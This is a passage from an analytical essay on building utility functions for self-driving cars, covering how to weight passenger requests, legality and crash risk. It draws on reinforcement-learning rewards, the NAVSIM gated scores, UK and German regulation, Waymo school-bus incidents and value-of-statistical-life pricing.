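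A request made during the ride is more specific. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car that takes spoken requests. A language model sorts each request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop", and the car switches to a matching reward. The comfort reward halves the weight on speed and subtracts the square of the jerk. Requests have their own bias, since a passenger who asks for "fast" doesn't say how much discomfort or risk she would accept, and she may not see the cyclist ahead.

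Adapting to a passenger without asking is harder, because some people don't want a car to drive the way they do. *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su and Jia, 2024) describes a simulator study in which younger participants preferred a familiar driving style and older participants preferred an unfamiliar one.

### One passenger's wishes and other people's risk

Giving more weight to a passenger's time when she is in a hurry can put other people at greater risk, even though it seems reasonable. Suppose pulling out early saves half a minute and adds a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring a cyclist, and the function counts such an injury as heavily as a million minutes of delay. The expected harm equals one minute of delay, so the car waits. If the passenger's request to hurry triples the value of her time, the saving counts as a minute and a half, so the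 car pulls out and exposes the cyclist to the added risk.

Braoui and colleagues' rewards have this property. The fast and comfort modes share a collision penalty, traffic rules and the weight on a short time to collision, but the fast mode doubles the reward for speed. At the speed limit with 0.9 seconds to a collision, the speed and time-to-collision terms add up to about −0.1 in comfort mode and +1.4 in fast mode. The reward for the stop request goes further, penalising any action other than slowing down. The program's input includes the vehicle ahead but not the one behind, so it cannot account for a lorry following closely.

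One way to limit this is to let a passenger's request change only the trade-offs between outcomes she bears herself, such as her time, comfort and fare. Outcomes for other people would keep a fixed weight relative to an ordinary passenger's minute. In the example, the cyclist's risk would still be compared with half a minute, however urgent the trip. This would also remove the incentive to exaggerate that comes from letting passengers declare a trip highly consequential. The drawback is that the car would do no more for a passenger in a real emergency than for one who is slightly late.

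Most of a passenger's wishes also affect other people. If she asks for a gentle ride, her car may drive slowly and delay the traffic behind it, and in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' simulation, gentler limits led to more collisions. The car would have to follow her request in ordinary driving but ignore it when someone steps into the road.

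## Measuring legality: rules, penalties and exceptions

The utility function needs a separate measure of how well the car obeys the law, because a passenger may trade some of her own comfort for an earlier arrival but has no authority to waive a speed limit. The function could account for legality in at least three ways. It could subtract the expected penalty for each offence. It could measure how far the car departs from each rule, whether or not anyone would punish it. Or it could treat the law as a hard limit and reject any drive that breaks it.

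### Fines as prices

Measuring legality by penalties is appealing because legislators have already done some of the weighting. A designer doesn't have to work out from scratch how much worse it is to run a red light than to overstay at a parking meter. But penalties come as fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally prison time, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert one into another. With a driverless car, there may also be no one to imprison.

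Even if every penalty were a fine, it would enter the function as a price. Suppose running a red light costs $100 and the police catch one offence in 500. The expected fine is 20 cents. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that equals 36 seconds of waiting, so at an empty junction the function would favour running any red light that would delay the car for longer. A camera that catches every offence raises the expected fine to $100, or five hours of waiting, so a strong optimiser would learn where the cameras are and obey the law there.

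Knox and colleagues add that penalties leave out the costs to other people, including the police and the courts. Adding those costs could count some twice, because the collision attribute may already include them. Someone would also have to compile the driving laws and penalties of every region where the car operates.

Penalties still indicate how seriously a society takes each offence. A designer could weight each offence by its fine and ignore the chance of getting caught. That removes the incentive to look for cameras, but the function then needs its own way to detect offences and measure their severity.

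### From legal text to violation score

Computer scientists usually write traffic rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for stating what must be true over time. G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", and ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then". *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) cites several groups that have translated German road traffic regulations directly into formal logic.

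Those regulations say that the distance to the vehicle in front must, as a rule, be large enough for the driver to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. To turn this into a formula, a designer has to make three decisions:

1. **Which vehicle is "in front".** The natural choice is the nearest one ahead in the same lane.
2. **What "brakes suddenly" means.** The designer needs a figure for how hard the front car might brake, and others for the rear car's response time and braking. With the values used earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the minimum distance d_min is 22.8 metres when both cars travel at 50 km/h.
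3. **What "as a rule" allows.** If another driver cuts in, the gap is suddenly too short through no fault of the car behind. The designer might allow it three seconds to drop back.

The result is

G( (vehicle_ahead ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → gap ≥ d_min )

which means that at every moment, if there is a vehicle ahead and it has not just cut in, the gap must be at least d_min.

A drive either satisfies this formula or it doesn't. To measure how badly a drive violates it, the designer can use the shortfall, d_min − gap. A common method, from a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, scores the drive by its worst moment. If one car drops to 18 metres for two seconds and another stays at 18 metres for a minute, both get the same score, a worst shortfall of 4.8 metres. Adding up the shortfall over time separates them, giving the first car 9.6 metre-seconds and the second 288.

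Other rules need other scales:

| Rule | Possible measure | Example | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | metres short × seconds | 18 metres behind for a minute at 50 km/h | 288 |
| Speed limit | km/h over × seconds | 10 km/h over for a minute | 600 |
| Red light | seconds since the light turned red | crossing the line after two seconds | 2 |
| Stopped school bus | number of illegal passes | one pass | 1 |

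Adding the raw scores would make a minute of mild speeding 600 times as bad as passing a school bus while children get off. Each rule therefore needs a weight as well as a scale. The designer can't derive either from the logic, but the relative size of the fines might help.

### Rules with no number in them

The following-distance rule is one of the easier rules to formalise, because physics determines whether a driver can stop in time. California's basic speed law is harder to formalise because it forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility and traffic.

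A designer can quantify a "reasonable" speed by requiring the car to be able to stop within the distance it can see. In fog with 40 metres of visibility and a response time of half a second, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² may travel at up to 58 km/h. If the road is wet and the designer assumes braking of only 2 m/s², the limit falls to 42 km/h. A court might find either speed unreasonable outside a school, where a child can appear much closer than 40 metres away.

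That happened in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a driverless taxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child near her elementary school and left her with minor injuries. According to Waymo's statement, quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A simple calculation suggests that a car travelling at just under 16 mph would have stopped in time if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. Whether 17 mph was a reasonable speed there depends, then, on a difference of little more than 1 mph. No formula based on the posted limit could determine whether it was, and nobody could have known the exact distance in advance.

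Salem and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who wants to cross beside a marked crossing instead of on it. A designer might reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child may think that she has right of way. Passengers may also expect the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues have designers record each assumption, instead of looking for a general formula for such cases. The records can be read by both people and software, so others can trace a manoeuvre back to the rule and the interpretation behind it. In their two German example scenarios, writing the assumptions down helped to identify gaps in the specification. Recording an assumption doesn't make it correct, but it allows a regulator who disagrees with the one about the child to find it.

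### Hard limits and the blocked lane

A hard limit avoids the problem of choosing weights, since any violation disqualifies the drive. But sometimes every available action breaks a rule. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the driver may be able to clear the way only by crossing the stop line. Both staying put and moving break a rule, so the function disqualifies both and gives no basis for choosing between them.

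In other situations the car has a legal option, but it is absurd. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane next to a solid white line. A car that may never cross the line has to wait until someone tows the lorry away, even if the road is clear for half a kilometre and passing would take five seconds.

A designer can write the exception into the rule:

G( crosses_line → (lane_blocked ∧ oncoming_clear) )

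If the rule includes the exception, a justified crossing is not a violation and incurs no penalty. Alternatively, the function can keep the plain rule and reduce the penalty for breaking it while the lane is blocked. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They start from the general German ban on crossing solid lines, which they say has an exception for a blocked lane.

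One study used 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an 80-metre route and an object blocking the lane. The reward is based on three rules, which require the car to avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. All three have the form G(…), where G means "always", so a planned path that breaks a rule at any point incurs a penalty of −1. For the lane and road rules, this penalty is multiplied by the distance driven. All three rules have full weight in ordinary driving, but when the car approaches an obstacle, the weight on the lane and road rules falls to a tenth while the weight on the collision rule stays the same. The idea of ordering rules by importance in a "rulebook" came from Censi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019 but did not implement it.

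Bogdoll and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, DreamerV3 and Rainbow. When the algorithms controlled steering and acceleration directly, both failed, and the rulebook made no clear difference. DreamerV3 did much better when it chose among ready-made paths. Adding the rulebook to that version improved it further, though it still didn't complete every scenario. Most of its failures came from returning to the original lane too early.

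The reward may explain why the rulebook helped less than the ready-made paths did. Finishing in the correct lane earns 60 points and standing still earns nothing. If the lane rule has a scaling factor of 1, a pass that uses 20 metres of the opposite lane loses 20 points at full weight and 2 at the exception's reduced weight. The car ends up with 40 or 58 points, so passing beats waiting even without the exception. At most, the exception made that policy easier for the program to find.

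The study has other limits as a model of lawful exceptions. The simulator notified the car when the lane was blocked, so the program never had to determine this. Each scenario consisted only of a route and an obstacle, with no oncoming traffic, which a human driver would have to check for. The reduced weight also applied to leaving the road, so driving along the pavement carried the same penalty as using the other lane, although the legal exception covered only crossing the line.

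Bogdoll and colleagues expected that extending the rulebook to more rules and scenarios would take extensive engineering. Abouelazm, who worked on the study, later co-wrote *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which ranks driving objectives by priority instead of adding them up.

### What regulators require

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines legality as a probability, so a vehicle travels legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act sets a hard limit on the risk of breaking the law rather than on each offence. A limit of zero would rule out driving altogether, because every trip carries some risk of an infraction. The Act doesn't put a number on "acceptably low". Even a low rate can produce regular infractions across a large fleet. At one infraction per 10,000 trips, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a week would commit about ten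 a week.

The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which the government must write so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver. In June 2026 the Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The first of its ten principles is that vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits, road markings and temporary restrictions (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government will use the statement to authorise vehicles and to assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

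The principles describe behaviour and set no numerical targets. The trade association techUK supports that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and asks regulators to judge behaviour in context. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that the duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users seems weaker than the careful and competent standard. Neither phrase specifies how much delay a vehicle should accept for a cyclist's sake, which the designer of a utility function needs to know. In October 2026 the department was analysing the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement, and the government aims to have the whole framework in place in 2027.

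German law covers the case of the blocked lane. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required a car with an autonomous driving function to obey the traffic rules on its own. If the car can't continue without breaking a rule, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. The supervisor decides whether to approve it, and the car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. The law leaves exceptions to a person, so the designer doesn't have to write them all down. But the utility function still has to value the time spent waiting for an answer and account for the chance that the answer is wrong.

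UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021, requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The British consultation discusses a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, and techUK considers the careful and competent standard consistent with international regulation.

When a driverless car broke a traffic law in California, police had no driver to ticket. A state law passed in 2024 and effective 1 July 2026 lets them send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The notice carries no fine, although it can lead the state's motor vehicle department to act against the company. A utility function that counted only fines would therefore give these offences a weight of zero.

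### Passing a stopped school bus

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin began to report Waymo taxis that failed to stop. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software by 17 November, but that by 1 December the Austin district had counted 20 violations since the start of the school year, including some after the update. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. In autumn 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of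 the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Waymo said in January that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, so a utility function that scores only harm done would not penalize them. One that scores risk might penalize them only slightly if it relied on the car's estimate of the danger, because a car that passes slowly and detects no child in its path will calculate a low risk. The rule protects children the car has not detected, and children may cross because they trust traffic to stop.

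The details also matter for how a designer writes the formula. In the Atlanta incident that prompted the first federal investigation, the car stopped beside the bus and then drove round the front of it while students were getting off. Suppose the designer had written the rule as

bus_signals_on → F(stopped)

so that the car must stop at some moment. The Atlanta car would have passed. The correct version is

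G( bus_signals_on → ¬passes_bus )

which applies for as long as the signals are on. The exception for blocked lanes needs a similar correction. A stopped bus blocks the lane just as a broken-down lorry does, so a rule that lets the car pass any obstacle when the road is clear would permit exactly what the school bus law forbids.

A correct formula can still give the wrong score if its inputs are wrong. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's statement that the Atlanta car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after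 hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to the National Transportation Safety Board and adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

If the function took its inputs from the car's own record, this drive would count as legal, because the car had good evidence that the signals were off. Scoring the drive correctly requires evidence from outside the car, such as the video from the bus. The car can act only on the information it has, but a function that relies on the same information will never penalise it for errors in its perception or in what it was told.

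Waymo is confident that its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it says that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo's taxis did so about two dozen times, but there are also far fewer of them than human drivers in the city. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered.

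### Who answers for the software

When a human supervises the software, penalties can fall on someone who didn't design it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road in what the company calls "full self-driving" mode, sometimes crashing and injuring people. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that the investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and that the number of complaints rose from 58 to 62 by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over at any time. If a driver gets the ticket for a red light that the software ran, the company's expected penalty is zero, even though a robotaxi running the light would commit the same violation.

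Supervision can also hide violations. If the driver brakes just before the software would have run a red light, the drive is legal and gets a perfect score. To judge the software, the function has to count the intervention, or engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

Tesla's robotaxis face a separate complaint about speeding in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reports that NHTSA estimates the complaint concerns about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence consists of three videos and four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. As of October 2026, the agency had not decided whether to open a formal investigation. School zones complicate a legality measure because the limit often changes with the time of day, so a car that relies on a stored map can be legal at noon and speeding at three o'clock.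 The km/h-seconds scale also gives driving 10 km/h over the limit the same score outside a school as on an empty motorway. The greater danger to children should be counted once, under harm, but if the law also punishes speeding more severely near schools, the rule should have a higher weight there too.

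## Adding attributes up: weights, gates and money

The measures described so far come in probabilities of injury, minutes, metres per second squared and km/h-seconds of speeding. A utility function has to combine them into one number, and most published rewards do this with a weighted sum. Knox and colleagues point out that this linear form is an assumption that could be wrong.

### When a weighted sum is justified

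Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for adding attributes in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard text of multiattribute utility theory. A weighted sum fits a person's preferences only if the attributes are *additively independent*, which means that the person's preferences among gambles depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, not on which levels occur together.

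Two coin tosses can test this. Suppose rides last ten or twenty minutes and are either smooth or rough. The first toss gives a short smooth ride or a long rough one, and the second gives a short rough ride or a long smooth one. Both tosses give a short ride half the time and a smooth ride half the time, so every weighted sum scores them equally. But the passenger from earlier loses 0.4 for each minute in which she can work and 1 for each minute that is too rough for reading, so she loses 12 on average with the first toss and 9 with the second. She prefers the second because its rough ride is the short one, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

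Other pairs of attributes probably pass. Hardly anyone minds whether the trips that burn more fuel are also the ones that make more noise.

Knox and colleagues give a more extreme case, a utility function that counts a drive as a success only if the car reaches its destination without a collision. Suppose one policy succeeds on half its drives and collides before arriving on the rest. Another arrives after a collision on half its drives and stops short without one on the rest. A weighted sum of arrival and collision avoidance gives both policies the same average score, although the first succeeds half the time and the second never does.

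Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition, *mutual utility independence*. It requires only that preferences among gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. For two attributes x and y, each scaled from 0 to 1, utility then has the form

U = a x + b y + (1 − a − b) x y

If a and b add up to 1, the product term disappears and leaves a weighted sum. If both are 0, only the product term remains, as in the example of arriving without a collision. Some preferences violate even this condition. On an overnight trip, for example, a passenger may want a longer ride if it is smooth enough to sleep and a shorter one if it isn't.

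Designers can sometimes remove an interaction by choosing different attributes. Instead of duration and smoothness, the function can count minutes in which the passenger can work, weighted −0.4, and minutes in which she can't, weighted −1. The weighted sum then reproduces her preferences exactly.

### The prices hidden in the weights

Even where a sum is appropriate, every pair of weights sets an exchange rate between two outcomes. Designers rarely see these rates because each weight applies to a different unit. Converting everything to one unit makes the rates explicit.

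The LeTS-Drive reward subtracts 1 point for each second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision. At the system's average speed of 1.35 m/s, the collision penalty is about 2,320 points, the same as for 39 minutes of delay. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, this prices hitting a pedestrian at walking pace at about $13. In the junction reward of Isele and colleagues, a collision carries the same penalty as 200 seconds of waiting, or $1.11 at the same hourly rate. Few designers would have chosen either price in dollars, although a penalty in the thousands looks severe. In the 2017 CARLA reward, two metres of progress offset driving fully onto the pavement.

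The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the attribute it multiplies. If a designer measures progress in kilometres instead of metres but keeps the same weight, progress becomes a thousand times less important. Scaling every attribute from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what 0 and 1 represent. A weight of 2 on discomfort makes the car far gentler if 1 represents a slightly firm stop than if it represents the hardest braking the tyres allow.

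### Gated scores

A *gate* multiplies the whole score and sets it to zero when the car breaks a basic requirement, so no amount of progress can compensate. The PDM score (PDMS) of the benchmark introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024) works this way. It takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, an earlier rule-based planner. The program under test sees recorded sensor data and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then executes the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

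PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The second version of the benchmark, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) presented in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, uses an extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The table defines the terms, with details of the scoring rules from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*.

| Term | What earns full marks | Possible values | Role in PDMS | Role in EPDMS |
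|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | hitting nothing through the car's own fault | 0, ½, 1 | gate | gate |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | keeping every corner of the car on the drivable area | 0, 1 | gate | gate |
| DDC, driving direction compliance | not driving against the traffic | 0, ½, 1 | none | gate |
| TLC, traffic light compliance | not entering an area closed by a red light | 0, 1 | none | gate |
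| EP, ego progress | getting as far as a rule-based planner judges safely possible | 0 to 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| TTC, time to collision | never being within a second of an at-fault collision at constant speed and heading | 0, 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| C, comfort | keeping acceleration, jerk and turning within limits | 0, 1 | weight 2 | none |
| HC, history comfort | the same, including the motion just before the plan | 0, 1 | none | weight 2 |
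| EC, extended comfort | moving consistently with the previous plan | 0, 1 | none | weight 2 |
| LK, lane keeping | not staying far from the lane's centre for long | 0, 1 | none | weight 2 |

The gates make the overall score depend on which failures occur together. With a weighted sum, a program's average on each term is enough to calculate its overall score. The driving program TransFuser averaged 97.7% on NC, 92.8% on both DAC and TTC, 100% on comfort and 79.2% on progress. Putting those averages into the formula gives 80.1, but its actual PDMS was 84.0. The actual score was higher because TransFuser's failures tended to occur in the same scenes, and further failures can't lower a scene's score once it is zero. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reconstructing the score from averages in this way.

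Gates also give every failing plan the same score. A plan that puts one corner of the car over the edge of the road scores 0, and so does one that hits a pedestrian. If a child runs out and the car can miss her only by swerving onto the verge, the function doesn't rank swerving above hitting her. A weighted sum with a large collision penalty would correctly rank swerving higher.

Cao and colleagues also soften the gates by having the extended score ignore any violation that the human driver in the original recording committed too. This avoids penalising a planner for errors in the map labels, or for briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, and it handles the blocked lane without a written exception. But it also makes one driver's behaviour the standard. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a recording from Las Vegas in which the driver turns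 left in violation of a traffic light. In the scenes where human drivers had an extended score below 80, they averaged only 70.4% on traffic-light compliance. Some of those failures may be labelling errors, but a planner that copies a real violation loses no points for it.

### How much crashing a gated score tolerates

None of these papers calculates an indifference point, but the earlier test applies to their formulas. If a car stopped on an open road stays there for the next four seconds, it gets no marks for progress and full marks for everything else, so its PDMS is (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. An at-fault collision with another road user scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Driving therefore has the same expected score as standing still when the chance of a perfect plan is 7/12 and the chance of crashing is 42%. For EPDMS, standing still scores 11/16 and the break-even chance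 of crashing is 31%.

The benchmark's treatment of stationary cars mostly supports these figures. When the car is stopped, the scorer ignores collisions and skips the time-to-collision test. The figures don't apply when the rule-based planner finds less than about five metres of safe progress, because a stationary car then gets full marks for progress too. Standing still scores 1 in that case, so no risk is worth taking, which is right for a car at the back of a queue. The figures also don't describe a car that is already moving, since it cannot stop at once and may lose its comfort marks by braking hard.

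Li and colleagues say a plan can score zero by staying stationary, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules in their appendix. Under those rules, a stationary car that passes the gates keeps its marks for comfort and time to collision.

The tolerated risk is higher for less serious collisions. Hitting a static object, such as a bollard, sets NC to ½ instead of 0. The car would normally lose its time-to-collision marks too, leaving a score of ½ × 7/12 ≈ 0.29 if it still made full progress. Setting off then has a higher expected PDMS than standing still until the chance of hitting the bollard reaches about 59%.

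Relative to standing still, a collision lowers the score 1.4 times as much as a perfect plan raises it. Each plan lasts four seconds, so a collision is equivalent to 5.6 seconds without progress. At 36 km/h a perfect plan covers 40 metres, so the formula used earlier gives a threshold of 76 metres per crash for PDMS and 108 metres for EPDMS.

Averaging the score over a whole drive makes the problem worse. If a car drives perfectly for five minutes and then crashes, 74 of its 75 four-second plans score 1 and the last scores 0. The average is 0.99, well above the 0.58 for staying parked, so the averaged score would fail the preference-order check.

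Another benchmark, Bench2Drive, has the same fault for a different reason. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the benchmark's driving score as a combination of the share of the route completed and penalties for violations. The penalties multiply that share, so a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores more, unless the penalty reduces its score to 0.

The four-second benchmark is meant for comparing planners on difficult scenes, not for use as a utility function for driving. *S2Planner* notes that it doesn't measure long drives in which other road users react. *NAVSIM* lists fuel efficiency among its omissions and says that other ways of combining the terms may become necessary. Waiting four seconds also differs from cancelling a trip, because the car can set off in the next plan.

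Risk tolerance still affects which planner scores highest. Li and colleagues varied the weight their program gave to time to collision when choosing among its own proposed plans. Tripling that weight relative to progress raised average NC from 98.8 to 99.1 and time to collision from 96.0 to 97.1, while progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0. The more cautious version lost about a quarter fewer points to collisions, but its PDMS was slightly lower (92.6 versus 92.8). A gap that small could be noise, but a function with a sensible risk tolerance would have scored the cautious version clearly higher.

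*NAVSIM* justifies its weights by reporting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition keep their order when all the weights are equal. That shows the ranking of those three is robust, but not that the weights are right. Developers also use the score as a training signal. The planner trained with it in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored 95.6, above the 94.8 that *NAVSIM* reports for human drivers.

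### Pricing everything in one currency

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that a designer can add them without weights. The utility of a drive would be the change in expected net profit it causes, summed over all stakeholders. "Profit" would have to include benefits and harms that never appear in anyone's accounts, such as a pedestrian's injury. A designer could price these using people's willingness to pay. Researchers already use currency as the unit of reward in stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used it for a self-driving car's objective.

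Measuring the attributes in money replaces the weights with prices. Some prices come from published studies that outsiders can dispute, and a bad price is easier to recognise than a bad weight. Thirteen dollars for hitting a pedestrian is obviously wrong, but a formula like 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) is harder to judge. Payments between stakeholders cancel out when everyone's gains and losses are added up. The fare, for example, is a loss to the passenger and an equal gain to the taxi company.

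The most important price is the *value of a statistical life*, which governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. In the U.S. Coast Guard's explanation, a value of $13.2 million means that the average person would pay about $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, or would demand that much to accept it. If 100,000 people each pay $132, they spend $13.2 million and prevent one death on average. The figure does not measure what a particular person's life is worth.

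Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's (USDOT) 2020 value for preventing a death, $11.6 million. USDOT's value was $9.1 million for 2012 and is now $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, an increase that reflects changes in prices and real incomes. The department also assigns dollar values to preventing injuries (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, 2016), and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* describes the value of travel time as a critical factor in some of its decisions about rules.

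If time is valued at $20 an hour, one death counts as much as 710,000 hours (81 years) of delay. A manoeuvre that saves a minute is then worth 33 cents, and the function should reject it if it adds more than about a 1 in 43 million chance of killing someone.

Prices also turn the earlier severity curves into expected costs. Suppose a serious injury counts for a tenth of a death, or $1.42 million. On the invented injury curve, hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h has a 0.44 chance of causing serious injury, for an expected cost of about $625,000. At 30 km/h the chance is 0.11 and the expected cost about $156,000, so braking too late to prevent the collision is still worth about $469,000 if it slows the car from 50 to 30 km/h.

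### A candidate in dollars

A simple utility function for a 10 km commute could add the value of arriving and subtract the costs of the drive, including any crash.

| Item | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value of arriving | $12.00 | assumption |
| Ten minutes of the passenger's time | −$3.33 | assumed rate of $20 an hour |
| Energy and wear | −$2.00 | assumption |
| Pollution, noise and delay to others | −$0.67 | assumption |
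| **Net gain from an arrival** | **$6.00** | |
| Deaths in an average crash | −$52,000 | $14.2 million × 1.20 / 328 |
| Injuries, damage and delay in an average crash | −$98,000 | assumption |
| **Loss from an average crash** | **−$150,000** | |

The figure for deaths uses the official value of a statistical life and the AAA Foundation's crash rates for drivers in their thirties, and assumes one death per fatal crash. A designer would replace the assumed amounts with official values where they exist.

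Staying parked scores 0, so the three drives are in the right order. The odds at the indifference point are 150,000 / 6 = 25,000 arrivals per crash. Multiplying by the trip length gives a threshold of 250,000 km per crash. LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine published rewards, has a threshold of 1.02 km per crash.

The next table applies the candidate to cars that crash as often as different groups of American drivers. It uses the earlier figures for police-reported crashes and assumes the same average loss for every group.

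| Crash record | km per crash | Expected crash loss per trip | Net value of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk, aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | 3,000 | $500.00 | −$494.00 |
| Aged 16–17 | 112,000 | $13.40 | −$7.40 |
| In their thirties | 491,000 | $3.06 | $2.94 |
| In their sixties | 668,000 | $2.25 | $3.75 |

Under this function, a car would be allowed to drive if it were as safe as an ordinary adult driver, but would stay parked if it were only as safe as a sober 16-year-old. American law does let 16-year-olds drive, perhaps because their trips are worth more than $6, or because they need practice to improve.

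The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the designer counts deaths but leaves out injuries and damage, the threshold drops to 87,000 km per crash, which the 16-year-old's driving meets. The value of the trip matters just as much. The threshold is 25,000 km per crash for an urgent journey with a net gain of $60, and 1.5 million km for a trip to buy a snack with a net gain of $1. An economist would expect this, since people accept more risk for more important trips. But much of the risk falls on people who gain nothing from the journey, as in the case of the hurried passenger and the cyclist.

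The candidate also leaves out discomfort, fear and lawbreaking. Willingness to pay could provide prices for discomfort and fear. Fines don't provide a price for lawbreaking, because a fine is a payment from one stakeholder to another and cancels out in the total.

### Objections to the prices

Willingness to pay for safety rises with income. Suppose residents of a rich street would pay $284 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and residents of a poor street would pay $71. A function that used their own figures would value a life at $28.4 million in the rich street and $7.1 million in the poor one, so a car choosing between routes would take its risks in the poor street. Government analysts avoid this by using one figure for everyone, and a designer could do the same for lives and for time. But that figure is a political decision, and officials can change it. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids'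 Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the American consumer-safety regulator set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult value in 2024, then withdrew the policy in February 2026. National figures also differ between countries, so a fleet that used each country's own value would accept more deaths per minute saved where people are poorer.

A deeper objection is that safety can't always be traded for money. A pedestrian who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has not agreed to let a taxi impose that risk on her, and nobody pays her for it. The price also doesn't extend to large risks. At the same rate, a one-in-two chance of death would be priced at $7.1 million, but most people would refuse it for any amount. One reply is that a designer chooses the function before anyone knows who will be at the crossing, when each person still faces only a small risk. This reply is less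 convincing for a cyclist who rides the same dangerous road every morning.

Another reply is that any function that trades minutes against collisions implies a price, even if the designer never states one, as the $13 in LeTS-Drive shows. A designer can also state the price without relying on it alone, by combining it with limits that no saving can override. The U.S. Coast Guard similarly tells its economists that these values are not meant to be the sole basis for judging a regulation.

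Adding up very small benefits causes a related difficulty. At $20 an hour, saving one second on each of 2.6 billion trips is worth as much as preventing one death, and a large fleet could eventually make that many trips. Some people will accept the comparison, since drivers already trade speed against safety. Others will doubt that a second has any value to a passenger who wouldn't notice it. A designer who agrees with them could value only delays long enough to matter, but would then have to prevent many unnoticeable delays from adding up to a noticeable one.

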